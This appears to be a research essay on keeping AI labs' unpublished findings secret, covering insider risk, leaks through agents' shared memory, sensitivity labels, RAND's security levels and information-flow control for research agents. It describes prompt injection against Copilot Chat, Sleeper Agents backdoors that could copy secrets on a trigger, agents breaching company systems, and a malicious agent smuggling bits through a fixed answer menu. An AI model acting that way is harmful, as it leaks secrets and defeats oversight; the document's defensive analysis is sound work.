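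An assistant may have wider access than the people who use it. For example, a coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase might suggest a few lines from a restricted project to an engineer who isn't allowed to open that project's files. The engineer need not be looking for secrets, and may not realise that the suggestion contains one. The company's records would show that the assistant opened the file, which is routine, but might not show who learned what was in it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about such leaks.

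Outsiders can exploit this access too. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that could extract source code and access keys from a user's private projects. They used prompt injection, placing instructions for an AI system in text that it will read. A research agent reads a lot of text from outside the company, including papers and other people's code, so it has many chances to encounter such instructions.

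Shared memory lets a finding spread without any attacker. An agent working on the order of training data might save a note that putting the hardest documents last cuts training costs by a fifth. Weeks later, another agent might load that note while helping a different team and recommend the trick to an engineer. The engineer might then mention it to a friend at another company, thinking the agent had just come up with it or that it was common knowledge.

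Suppose ten people work on a restricted project, and its agents save their notes to a memory that other agents use to help 300 researchers. All 300 could now learn the finding, although the company's list of authorised people would still have only ten names on it. At Dean's insider rate of 0.5%, the chance that none of the 300 is compromised is 22%, compared with 95% for the original ten.

A model trained on internal research can also leak findings. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, and they can often explain a method that the data describes many times. If a company trained a model on transcripts of its agents' projects and then sold access to it, a customer might extract a secret method by asking about training techniques. The method might fit in one fairly short answer, about a kilobyte of text. The company could not prevent this by limiting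 outgoing data, because it sells the answers.

The customer would have trouble telling a real secret from an invention without running experiments, because a model asked how to train a better model will often produce a plausible method that its developer never used. Rivals could afford those experiments more easily than most other customers, particularly if the method could be tested in small runs. RAND's researchers take the danger of such leaks seriously enough to include control over the use of insights as training data in their second level of protection, which consists mostly of ordinary good practice.

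Keeping such a model for the company's own staff avoids this, unless someone steals the weights. Even an ordinary model's answers reveal something about its weights, and a thief who collects enough answers may be able to work out part of how the model is built. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of some OpenAI models through normal customer access. Experts consulted for RAND's earlier study disagreed widely about how far such attacks could go.

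The most sophisticated of these routes is to tamper with a model in advance. An attacker could plant examples in its training data so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase, date or situation, and then copies secrets to a less secure place. Nobody has publicly reported such a theft, but part of the mechanism works. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

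Tampering with a model would also change the insider calculation. If each of 200 employees independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that none is compromised is 37%. If a company instead runs 200 copies of one model, and there is a 0.5% chance that someone has tampered with it, the chance that none is compromised is 99.5%. But if someone has tampered with the model, all 200 copies are compromised, and between them they may have read almost everything the company has discovered.

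### What is known to have leaked

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not list any model weights among what was stolen. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, so Ding could have sent them all in one day using less than a hundredth of a 1-gigabyte daily cap.

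While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was setting up another. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge upheld the theft verdict but threw out the espionage counts, because there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

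Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept copying files for about eleven months. A professional spy with the same access would presumably have done better. Each count of theft carried a maximum of ten years, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one year less a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. That punishment may deter other employees less than the maximum would suggest.

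In 2023, an intruder took design details from employees' discussions on an internal OpenAI forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, and the public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from press reports.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration and sales. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post's account, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic said the agents reached only information about computer systems,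 sales and human resources, and that source code, customers' conversations with Claude and model weights were not affected. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

By Anthropic's account, Cathedral did not get any research findings. But an intruder would look for them in meeting transcripts and chat messages. If Anthropic's researchers had discussed an unpublished training method in a meeting whose transcript Cathedral could read, the intrusion would have exposed the method even though the weights and source code were safe. The speed of the intrusion is also worrying, because agents that can do this in half a day let an attacker in any of RAND's classes achieve more on the same budget.

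Another case involves spoken conversations. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgement. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Staff found the device about two days after it was installed, and its contents were encrypted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that, according to prosecutors, the engineer had no authority to enter the room and had used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

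The public does not know whether the device recorded anything valuable. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A recorder in a conference room was never likely to capture those, but people speak at about 150 words a minute, so somebody could read a kilobyte of findings aloud in a little over a minute. If the allegations are true, they support the intelligence specialists on RAND's panel, who took eavesdropping more seriously than the panel's ordinary cybersecurity specialists did.

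None of these four cases is known to have exposed weights, and no theft of a leading laboratory's best unreleased weights appears to be on public record. Weights have leaked in less serious cases. In October 2022, an intruder stole files from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and the weights of its image models appeared online. Those models were small enough that a cap of 1 gigabyte a day would have delayed the thief by only days or weeks. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA language models online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, so limits on their own servers could not have prevented those leaks.

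This record fits the argument from size, since the known leaks of weights involved small models or copies already outside the company, while two of the other four cases exposed design information held by leading developers. But it is poor evidence of how often either kind of theft happens. A state that had stolen a laboratory's weights would try to keep the theft secret, and the laboratory might never find out. Leaks of findings are even easier to miss, because they can happen without leaving a copied file or a hidden device behind. The experts on RAND's panel worried most about people talking, but none of the known cases involves an employee who told somebody too much.

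## Sorting machine-written research by sensitivity

If one person in 200 is leaking secrets, a company can let only about ten people see its most important findings. It can't be that strict with everything its agents write, because researchers need to see each other's results to build on them. It has to decide which findings deserve the strictest protection, but its agents write more than people can read.

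RAND leaves each organisation to decide how to sort its research by sensitivity. At the third level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect formal labels, such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", with criteria based on the harm disclosure would do. They suggest using their six properties, such as size and shelf life, to choose what to protect, but they don't give a procedure for doing so.

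The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group preparing AI companies to withstand attacks by the most capable states, has developed a Sensitivity Levels framework (SenL). Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts AI research that could help an adversary build comparable systems among the assets that need protection. But the five levels in the draft apply to jobs, and depend on how much access a job gives to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. A forum user called luiscosio, who reports having worked on SenL, instead describes it as a set of labels for assets such as weights, training data and agents' tools. Job levels help a company decide whom to trust with secrets, but not which research records contain them. No leading AI company appears to have published its own criteria for identifying those records.

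### A procedure built from RAND's properties

A finding needs protection if a rival would gain enough from it. The kind of protection that would work depends on how easily the finding could leak. A procedure should assess these two factors separately, because a finding that leaks easily may be worth very little to a rival.

A company can estimate the gain roughly as:

value = share of computing saved × months before rivals have it anyway × share of the saving that works elsewhere

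The first term is the size of the gain, which is not one of RAND's six properties. The second is shelf life, which is short if outsiders can observe the finding in a product. The third is transferability. The result is measured in months of a rival's training compute. It leaves out how better methods speed up later research, so it is more useful for ranking findings than for estimating their value.

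The table applies the procedure to three hypothetical findings: the trick with the order of the training data, a large program for cleaning web text, and a year's list of failed experiments. If a rival uses 10% of its computing on similar experiments and the list would let it skip half of them, the list would save it 5% of its total computing.

| | Data-ordering trick | Data pipeline | List of failed experiments |
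|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a rival's computing saved | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Months before rivals have it anyway | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Share of the saving that works elsewhere | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Value, in months of a rival's computing | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Size | 200 characters | 50,000 lines of code | 5,000 short entries |
| Where it exists | Code, logs, notes and people's heads | Mostly code | Logs and agents' memory |
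| Who needs it | Everyone who launches a training run | A small data team | Every agent that plans experiments |

A company that labels anything worth more than a month "highly restricted" would label the trick and the pipeline that way, and might label the list "restricted". These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so a few broad bands are better than a precise score. If rivals would discover the trick in three months instead of six, its value would fall to 0.6 months and it would drop a band.

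The trick and the pipeline are worth about the same but need different protection. The trick fits in a text message, so the company has to limit who knows it. Engineers who launch training runs need to use it, but a shared tool could apply the order for them without showing it. The pipeline is too long to memorise, so the company can protect it much as it protects weights, by keeping the code in one place and watching for large copies. Almost every entry in the list of failures is worthless by itself, so the company could let agents look up single entries and restrict access only to the full list.

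Findings that could help someone cause serious harm should be labelled without regard to how much they would save a rival laboratory. For example, a cheap post-training method that made a public model more dangerous might need the top label even if it saved a rival nothing.

The size of the gain is often the hardest thing to estimate, because the company may not know it until it tries the method in a large run, months after an agent recorded the finding. The company therefore needs a rule for findings that nobody has assessed yet.

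### Restrict at creation, or leave open until flagged

American law on nuclear information is the best-known example of restricting everything at creation. In 1946, Congress made nearly all information about designing atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using it for energy secret from the moment it exists. The information stays secret unless officials act to release it. This rule, known as "born secret", applies even to someone who works out a secret without access to classified documents. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer with no such access. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

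A company would find the rule easier to apply than the government did, since it owns its agents' records and doesn't have to censor outsiders. It could restrict every agent record about training methods from the start. Nobody would have to judge each record as it appears, and the company would already be protecting any method that later proved valuable. It could also lift a restriction later, but it couldn't undo a leak.

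For most other secrets, the United States now follows an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, which tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to. A company that took this approach would leave agents' records open to all its researchers until a person or a program flagged them. Agents could then learn from each other's work immediately, but a finding would be most exposed when it was newest and rivals were least likely to have it.

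Releasing government secrets can take a lot of work. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on which records to release (Congressional Research Service, 2025), reported a backlog of about 400 million pages at the National Archives. Old records were supposed to become public automatically after 25 years, but agencies kept referring them to one another for review. The board thought that agencies might hypothetically need millions more employees to handle digital records.

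The Public Interest Declassification Board warned in 2020 that the flow of classified electronic information could become "completely unmanageable". It had made similar recommendations in 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *PIDB Urges Modernization of Classification System*. The board's *Annual Report to Congress* shows that over-classification was still a focus of its meetings in 2025.

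Over-classification therefore persisted under an order that favours openness in doubtful cases, probably because officials risk punishment for wrongly releasing a secret but rarely for wrongly restricting a harmless document. A company's managers would face the same incentives, so a policy of openness by default might not keep much research open. The born-secret rule also slowed the release of other records. A 1998 law made agencies check old files page by page for stray nuclear secrets unless the files were highly unlikely to contain any.

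An order that President Reagan signed in 1982 suggests a compromise. When officials doubted whether information needed to be classified, they had to protect it as if it were until a senior official decided, within 30 days. Similarly, a company could restrict each new record to the project that produced it, then open it to other researchers after 30 days unless someone had labelled it sensitive or a flag on it was still awaiting review. This resembles RAND's second level of protection, where teams share sensitive research only with people who need it and wider access requires a reason. RAND's researchers think that level costs companies little.

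A time limit also prevents a backlog of unreviewed records. It doesn't help with flagged records, of which there could be many.

### Ten thousand records a day

Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 records a day, of which 100 are sensitive. A classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, flags 95% of the sensitive records and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each day it flags 95 sensitive records, misses 5, and flags 495 harmless ones, so only 16% of its 590 flags are correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flags takes 98 hours, or the full working day of about 12 people.

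Harmless records outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The company can reduce false alarms by setting the classifier to flag fewer records, but it will then miss more of the sensitive ones. The first three rows of the table give plausible results for the same classifier at different settings, and the last row is for a better classifier.

| Share of sensitive records caught | Share of harmless records flagged | Sensitive records missed each day | Flags each day | Share of flags that are right | Review time each day |
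|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 1 | 2,079 | 5% | 347 hours |
| 95% | 5% | 5 | 590 | 16% | 98 hours |
| 80% | 1% | 20 | 179 | 45% | 30 hours |
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 194 | 49% | 32 hours |

The choice of default matters most when there are too few reviewers. If the company has only five, they can check 240 of the 590 flags in a day. Of the 350 left unchecked, on average 56 are sensitive and 294 are harmless. If flagged records stay open until someone confirms the flag, the 56 sensitive ones remain exposed. If they stay closed, researchers lose access to the 294 harmless ones, and the backlog grows by 350 records every day.

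Thiergart and colleagues address a similar problem, which is that data entering a secure network might contain attacks on the company's models. They would let companies review either everything a detector flags or a sample large enough to check that the detector works, and they recommend stricter thresholds for riskier kinds of data. A company could do the same with its agents' records, for example by flagging research summaries more readily than crash logs, because a summary is more likely to state a conclusion.

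The queue of flagged records needs protection too. One in six records in the queue is sensitive, compared with one in 100 overall, so a thief who copied the queue would have much less to search through. If twelve reviewers could read the whole queue, that would also be more than the roughly ten people a company can safely trust with its best findings. The company should divide the queue by subject so that no reviewer sees everything.

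Grouping records by project would save much more time than adjusting the threshold. Suppose the day's records come from 200 projects with 50 records each, and the 100 sensitive ones come from five projects, 20 from each. The classifier would flag about 20 records in a sensitive project, but only two or three in a harmless one. If reviewers looked only at projects with ten or more flags, they would see the five sensitive projects every day and a harmless one about once a month. At an hour per project, they would need about five hours a day instead of 98. Restricting every record in the five sensitive projects would also protect the five that the classifier missed.

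Real errors would be less evenly spread. A classifier that misidentified a project's topic might miss all of that project's records. A project could also contain only one sensitive record, such as a note giving the best order for the training data, and so never reach ten flags. Reviewers should still check flagged summaries and memory notes one at a time for these reasons.

The company could check whether the classifier was getting worse by sampling the records it didn't flag. One full-time reviewer could read about 50 of these a day. If the classifier caught 95% of sensitive records, the reviewer would find one it had missed roughly every 38 days. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the reviewer would find one about every four days. The company could also run the classifier on old records already known to be sensitive. If it caught 190 out of 200, its true catch rate for records of that kind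 would probably be between 91% and 97%. This second test takes almost no human time, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier could recognise new kinds of sensitive records.

### Harmless records that reveal a secret together

A classifier that checks records one at a time can't detect a secret spread across several of them. Anyone who reads all forty logs from the data-ordering runs can sort them by error and find the three orders that helped, but a single log can't be used to tell which order is best, because there is nothing to compare it with.

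The 2009 executive order covers this problem, which security specialists call aggregation or compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. But they have to recognise such a collection first. One day's 10,000 records make about 50 million possible pairs, so a company couldn't check every pair, let alone larger collections.

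The time it takes to read a company's records used to provide some protection against theft. Suppose a secret recipe has eight parts, each in a different record, and a thief reads a random selection of the records. Reading half of them gives the thief a 0.4% chance of finding all eight parts (0.5^8), while reading 90% gives a 43% chance. A thief's own AI agent could read 90% of what the company's agents write, which no person could do.

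A company would do better to restrict bulk access to records than to restrict every record that might contribute to a secret, because nearly all of them might. For example, it could let researchers open individual logs but not download thousands of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include an alarm at their third level that goes off when someone repeatedly copies material from several restricted areas to one place.

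The company could also use its own agents to search for these combinations. It could give an agent the same access as an ordinary engineer and ask it to reconstruct a finding that engineers aren't supposed to know. If the agent succeeded, the records it used would show which collection to restrict. The agent's answer would contain the secret, so it would need the same label as the finding.

### Labels that spread and labels that expire

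Under the 2009 order, anyone who restates classified information in a new document has to carry over its markings. At RAND's fourth level, the operating system does this automatically, marking any file created from a labelled one, including copies and exports. If a company did the same for its agents' files, the classifier wouldn't need to recognise a sensitive finding again each time an agent rewrote it.

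Inheritance can quickly restrict too much work, though. Suppose that 1% of the notes in the agents' shared memory are restricted and that an agent loads 20 notes at random before it starts work. The chance that at least one is restricted is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, so 18% of what the agents write would inherit the label. If the next agents each loaded 20 notes from that output, 98% of their work would inherit it. Labels would spread more slowly in practice, because an agent mostly loads notes from its own project, but a company with a large shared memory could still end up restricting nearly everything.

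Restricted labels would spread more slowly if an agent's work inherited the label only when the agent used the restricted note. But it is hard to tell what an agent used, because everything it reads can affect what it writes. It is safer to keep restricted notes away from agents on other projects. A reviewer could also approve an unlabeled summary that leaves out the secret part.

Expiry dates limit how many labels build up. If a company labels 100 records a day and each label lasts six months, about 18,000 are in force at any time. Without expiry dates, it would have more than 180,000 after five years. The 2009 order requires officials to choose a date or an event for release when they first classify something, and a company could likewise set an expiry date based on its estimate of shelf life. The label on the data-ordering trick would expire after six months, and the one on the list of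 failures after eighteen.

Some labels should end early because someone else has published the finding or a product has revealed it. An agent could compare new papers and rivals' releases with the company's restricted findings and suggest which labels to remove. A match might cover only part of a finding. After o1 came out, for example, OpenAI had reason to stop protecting the idea of a reasoning model but keep protecting the training recipe. Rivals can rediscover a method without telling anyone, so labels on findings that never appear in public still need an expiry date.

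To avoid the National Archives' problem, each record should have one owner, and its label should expire on the set date unless the owner gives a reason to extend it. Once the label expired, the company's own researchers could read the record, but publishing it would be a separate decision.

Models trained on restricted records are harder to release. Under RAND's second level, a company can train on highly sensitive findings only if it deploys the model within the same security boundary. When the label on one finding expires, the company can't lift only that finding's restriction from the model, because the weights combine what the model learned from all its training data. The model would have to keep the strictest label and the latest expiry date of anything it was trained on. If the transcripts included the list of failed experiments, the company couldn't sell access to the model for eighteen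 months, by which time it would probably be obsolete. A company that wants to sell access to a model trained on transcripts therefore has to sort them before training.

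## Restricting which people and agents can read which findings

A label protects a finding only if unauthorized people and agents cannot open it. RAND's main tool for restricting access is the compartment, a set of findings that only named people may read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two reasons for dividing research this way: a thief who breaks into one compartment gets only part of the company's know-how, and fewer employees know enough to reproduce all of it. At each higher insight level, the boundaries are harder for both thieves and researchers to cross.

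### One request at five levels

RAND's researchers illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. Its training team has a secret recipe for training a model to a given ability with much less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of data. If the company has no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.

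ISL1 is basic security. The company monitors important computers for intruders, keeps experimental models off the public internet, and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that cover research findings. Chen and every other employee can now log in to a central repository and read the full recipe, so an attacker needs to take over only one account to get it.

At ISL2, people share sensitive research only with those who need it. The company also encrypts laptops, manages phones centrally, grants permissions by role and promptly removes access when people leave. Chen can no longer open the training team's repository. Her manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. The summary omits the recipe only because the leader chooses to leave it out.

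ISL3 makes the compartments formal. Each has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and the login system enforces the list. The company bans personal devices and USB drives from this work, restricts screen capture, screens new staff and monitors existing staff for unusual behaviour. In the example, the training team's compartment is ALPINE and Chen's is SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary without the techniques or settings and sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

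At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE staff must approve Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique mark. If she uses the summary in her own document, the operating system applies the same restrictions to that document. The most sensitive work moves to networks with no internet connection, in rooms shielded against radio and acoustic eavesdropping. Staff need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. They must also take holidays, partly so that whoever fills in for them might notice any misuse.

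At ISL5, the compartments occupy separate, hardened buildings. Their staff have government clearance or equivalent vetting, can't work remotely and might have to live on site. Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at once, and Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content handle her request. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people take it to a handover point on a removable drive.

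From ISL2 upwards, Chen receives much the same information, but the level affects how long she waits and how much a thief could get by breaking into her team's systems. The higher levels therefore mainly delay researchers who know what to ask. They do more harm when nobody knows there is a question to ask. At ISL5, for example, an ALPINE researcher will never hear Chen complain over lunch about a problem that the recipe would solve.

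### Why findings can have a lower level than weights

Each insight level requires the weight level of the same number, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company can therefore protect its weights more strongly than its findings, for example by combining WSL4 with ISL2. But a company at WSL2 would not reach ISL4 even if it adopted every extra measure for ISL4.

Besides RAND's point that weights may be the more likely target, another reason to choose WSL4 with ISL2 is that it disrupts researchers' work less than ISL4 would. Most researchers can use a model without touching its weight file, so strict rules about the file affect few of them. ISL4 changes how everyone who knows a protected finding talks, travels and works. Those restrictions may be excessive for a finding that rivals will have in six months anyway.

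But the combination leaves a large gap, because a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee who couldn't get the weights might still get the findings. A company can narrow the gap by setting a level for each compartment, with ISL4 for a handful of findings and ISL2 for the rest.

### Adapting the scheme to research agents

RAND wrote most of these measures with human readers in mind. The table's second column lists RAND's recommendations, and the third lists inferences about how a company could extend them to agents.

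| Measure | RAND's recommendation | Inference for research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | By role at ISL2; lists of named people and temporary administrator rights at ISL3 | An agent can read a record only if its task requires it and the person it works for may read it too |
| Memory | Few or no shared databases between the most sensitive compartments at ISL4 | Each compartment's agents have a separate memory |
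| Transfers | A cleared researcher writes a sanitised summary at ISL3 | An agent inside the compartment drafts the summary, and a person releases it |
| Derived work | Restrictions follow copies and exports of a file at ISL4 | Restrictions follow whatever an agent writes after reading a restricted record |
| Training | The company reviews any training on sensitive findings and keeps the model within the same security boundary at ISL2 | A model trained on one compartment's findings works only in that compartment |

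The permission rule would stop an assistant from showing an engineer code that the engineer isn't allowed to open. The company would have to enforce it with software outside the agent, because an agent might ignore an instruction. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident this year in which OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and exploited a flaw to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such agents could also get around a rule that exists only in their prompts. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the things the field should work on.

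Separate memories would prevent the spread described earlier, in which a secret held by ten people reached 300 researchers through their agents. But they can make weights harder to protect. If five compartments run on unconnected networks, each needs its own copy of the model, so a thief has five places to steal the weights from instead of one. The compartments could share one model server, but it would then handle text from all of them.

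Training is the hardest step to reverse. A model trained on records from both ALPINE and SUMMIT might repeat either team's secrets, so only people cleared for both should use it, and at ISL5 there may be no such people. A company could avoid this by training its main model only on unrestricted records and letting agents look up restricted findings while they work. If training on the findings would help a lot, the company could train a small set of extra weights for each compartment and load them only there. These weights would need the same protection as the findings, and the file might be small enough that a limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent its theft. The company should also record which findings went into each model, so that it knows which labels the model needs.

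### Tracking what an agent has read

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that determines whether an agent may open a record, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Information-flow control governs that later use. Software labels each piece of data, gives anything made from several pieces the combined restrictions of all of them, and checks the label before the agent sends anything out.

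A label can be a list of permitted readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which persons A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read work based on both. This rule is awkward at ISL5, because if nobody belongs to both ALPINE and SUMMIT, nobody may read what an agent produces by combining information from the two.

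Most tests of these systems measure whether they stop prompt injection, the kind of attack that worked on GitHub's Copilot Chat. Kolluri and colleagues built a planner called Prudentia on top of FIDES, an earlier system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). On one benchmark, attackers diverted ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia.

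Such defences had cut the share of tasks that agents completed by up to 30% on another benchmark, AgentDojo. But Kolluri and colleagues point out that this comparison favoured the undefended agents because they effectively had unlimited human approvals. They instead measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24%. Basic flow control raised this to 36%, FIDES to 50% and Prudentia to 59%, because the software could show that more actions were safe. Companies that already make people approve their agents' actions could therefore gain both security and speed.

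These results are weaker evidence about keeping research secret. The tests assume that the agent's own model is trustworthy, so they don't show what would happen if someone had tampered with it. The tasks were also everyday ones, such as banking and travel, in which an agent seldom needs to combine different teams' secrets.

Research agents would often need to, so restrictions would spread through their work, as in the earlier example of a shared memory. Gregory and colleagues simulated this "label creep" without language models. Their simulated agents divided tasks of 20 steps among themselves, and some steps involved sensitive data. Once an agent had seen sensitive data, everything it did later counted as sensitive, and the researchers measured the share of steps affected.

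With five agents and four sensitive steps, sending all messages through a central coordinator increased the share of steps labeled sensitive by about five percentage points over direct links, because the coordinator picked up labels from messages it was only passing on. Using more agents reduced the share, as did giving the sensitive steps to only a few of them. But more agents also mean more links to monitor, from 10 links for 5 agents to 190 for 20 if every agent can contact every other. Even the best team layout left many harmless steps restricted, and the researchers concluded that a company also needs a safe way to lower labels.

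More precise tracking is difficult because everything an agent reads can affect what it writes. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the input someone could learn from the output, and restricting the output only when that amount is large enough.

Agents are still easier to track than people, because a company can keep a complete record of the text it gave an agent. But if Chen reads the summary on Monday and writes down its main point from memory on Tuesday, the operating system can't detect that the new document needs a label.

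### Getting a useful fact out of a compartment

Somebody has to decide when a fact is safe to release. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left automatic release out of Prudentia because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation. In RAND's example, the ALPINE researchers make this decision. That works for one request from Chen, but agents could send many more. If 200 agents each request one fact a day and a person needs 15 minutes to check each answer, the checks take 50 hours a day. ISL4 requires two approvals, which doubles this to 100 hours, or full-time work for 12 or 13 people. Only about ten people can safely know a company's best findings.

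Limiting agents to a fixed set of answers would reduce the checking needed. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent creates a temporary "child" agent to read restricted or untrusted material. The child can return only an answer in an approved form, and the main agent never sees what the child read. Across the benchmarks, agents under the system completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Unlike Prudentia's designers, Kravchenko and colleagues assume that the model might try anything. They warn that a malicious child could still choose a false answer from the fixed set.

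For Chen, the menu of answers could be that the recipe's savings rise, fall or stay the same as the share of computer code in the data grows. An answer from a menu of 16 can leak at most four bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A 200-character description of a finding takes up 1,600 bits as ordinary text, or perhaps 250 if compressed well, so a malicious child would need about 60 answers to smuggle it out, and a limit of 20 answers would prevent that.

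The limit protects a recipe with many settings much better than a simple trick. An outsider who already knew that the secret was one of forty ways to order the training data would need only 5.3 bits to identify it, and two answers could provide that much. A company should therefore base the limit on what outsiders don't yet know, and it may have to refuse all questions about the simplest findings.

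Summaries in ordinary prose need a different check. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate call to a language model, which compares the proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated. This check would block Chen's summary, which is deliberately about the recipe. A company could instead use the reconstruction test described earlier, giving an outside agent only the summary. If the agent worked out the recipe, the company would need to cut more from the summary.

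### Whether agents make compartments cheaper

Dividing findings into compartments hinders research because new ideas often combine old ones. Suppose a company has 100 findings, which make 4,950 pairs. If it divides them into five compartments of 20, only 950 of the pairs, or 19%, have both findings in the same compartment. The real loss would be smaller because a sensible company would keep related findings together, but it would be most likely to separate findings that combine in surprising ways.

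*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) argues that research agents, like human scientists, do better when they can build on each other's partial results. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, May 2026), agents tried to improve the training of a small language model whose error started at 0.998. Agents that shared their results reduced the error to 0.9777, while agents working alone reduced it to 0.9833, which is 72% of the improvement. The effect of working alone varied greatly between tasks. The score fell from 0.924 to 0.435 on a problem about communication between cells, but only from 0.867 to 0.853 on one about drug safety.

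In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without access to the record of earlier experiments. Ten specialist agents with the record made 16 improvements in 200 trials and reduced the error of the model they were training by 0.73%. Without it, they made three improvements and reduced the error by 0.33%. A single agent with the record reduced the error by 0.52%, although it worked about an eighth as fast as the team. A small team that can read its earlier results may therefore lose less of the improvement than a large team that can't.

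Both experiments restrict agents more than real compartments would, since each team would keep its own records and share them freely among its members. The experiments suggest that a company could lose roughly a quarter to a half of its agents' improvements if it isolated the agents completely, and less if it divided them into teams.

Some of the loss is duplicated work, which a company can avoid without sharing any results. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents were improving a program that reads XML files, and a coordinator suggested a different task for each agent. When the researchers withheld the suggestions, three agents all wrote code for the same feature, and none of it improved the score. Two of them later submitted files identical except for one name. The coordinator could have assigned tasks without revealing what other agents had found. But a coordinator that plans work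 for every compartment has information about what all of them are doing, so it needs at least as much protection as any of them.

Agents may also need less context than expected. Ning and colleagues gave each specialist agent only the current best version, its own recent trials and those of specialists in neighbouring areas. In one experiment, an agent found a faster way to run part of the training, and other agents used the time saved to train on more text. They needed to run the faster code and know that they had time to spare, and a shared tool could have made both possible without showing them the method.

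Another advantage is that a company can erase what an agent has read. RAND keeps people out of a second top-level compartment because they would bring what they knew from the first. A temporary agent could read both ALPINE and SUMMIT and report only whether it had found a promising combination, after which the company would erase everything it had read. Ten compartments make 45 pairs, few enough for agents to check them all regularly. People would then have to decide who may see a promising result, perhaps by creating a new compartment for it. The risk is that an agent running on a model someone had tampered with could see two sets of secrets at once.

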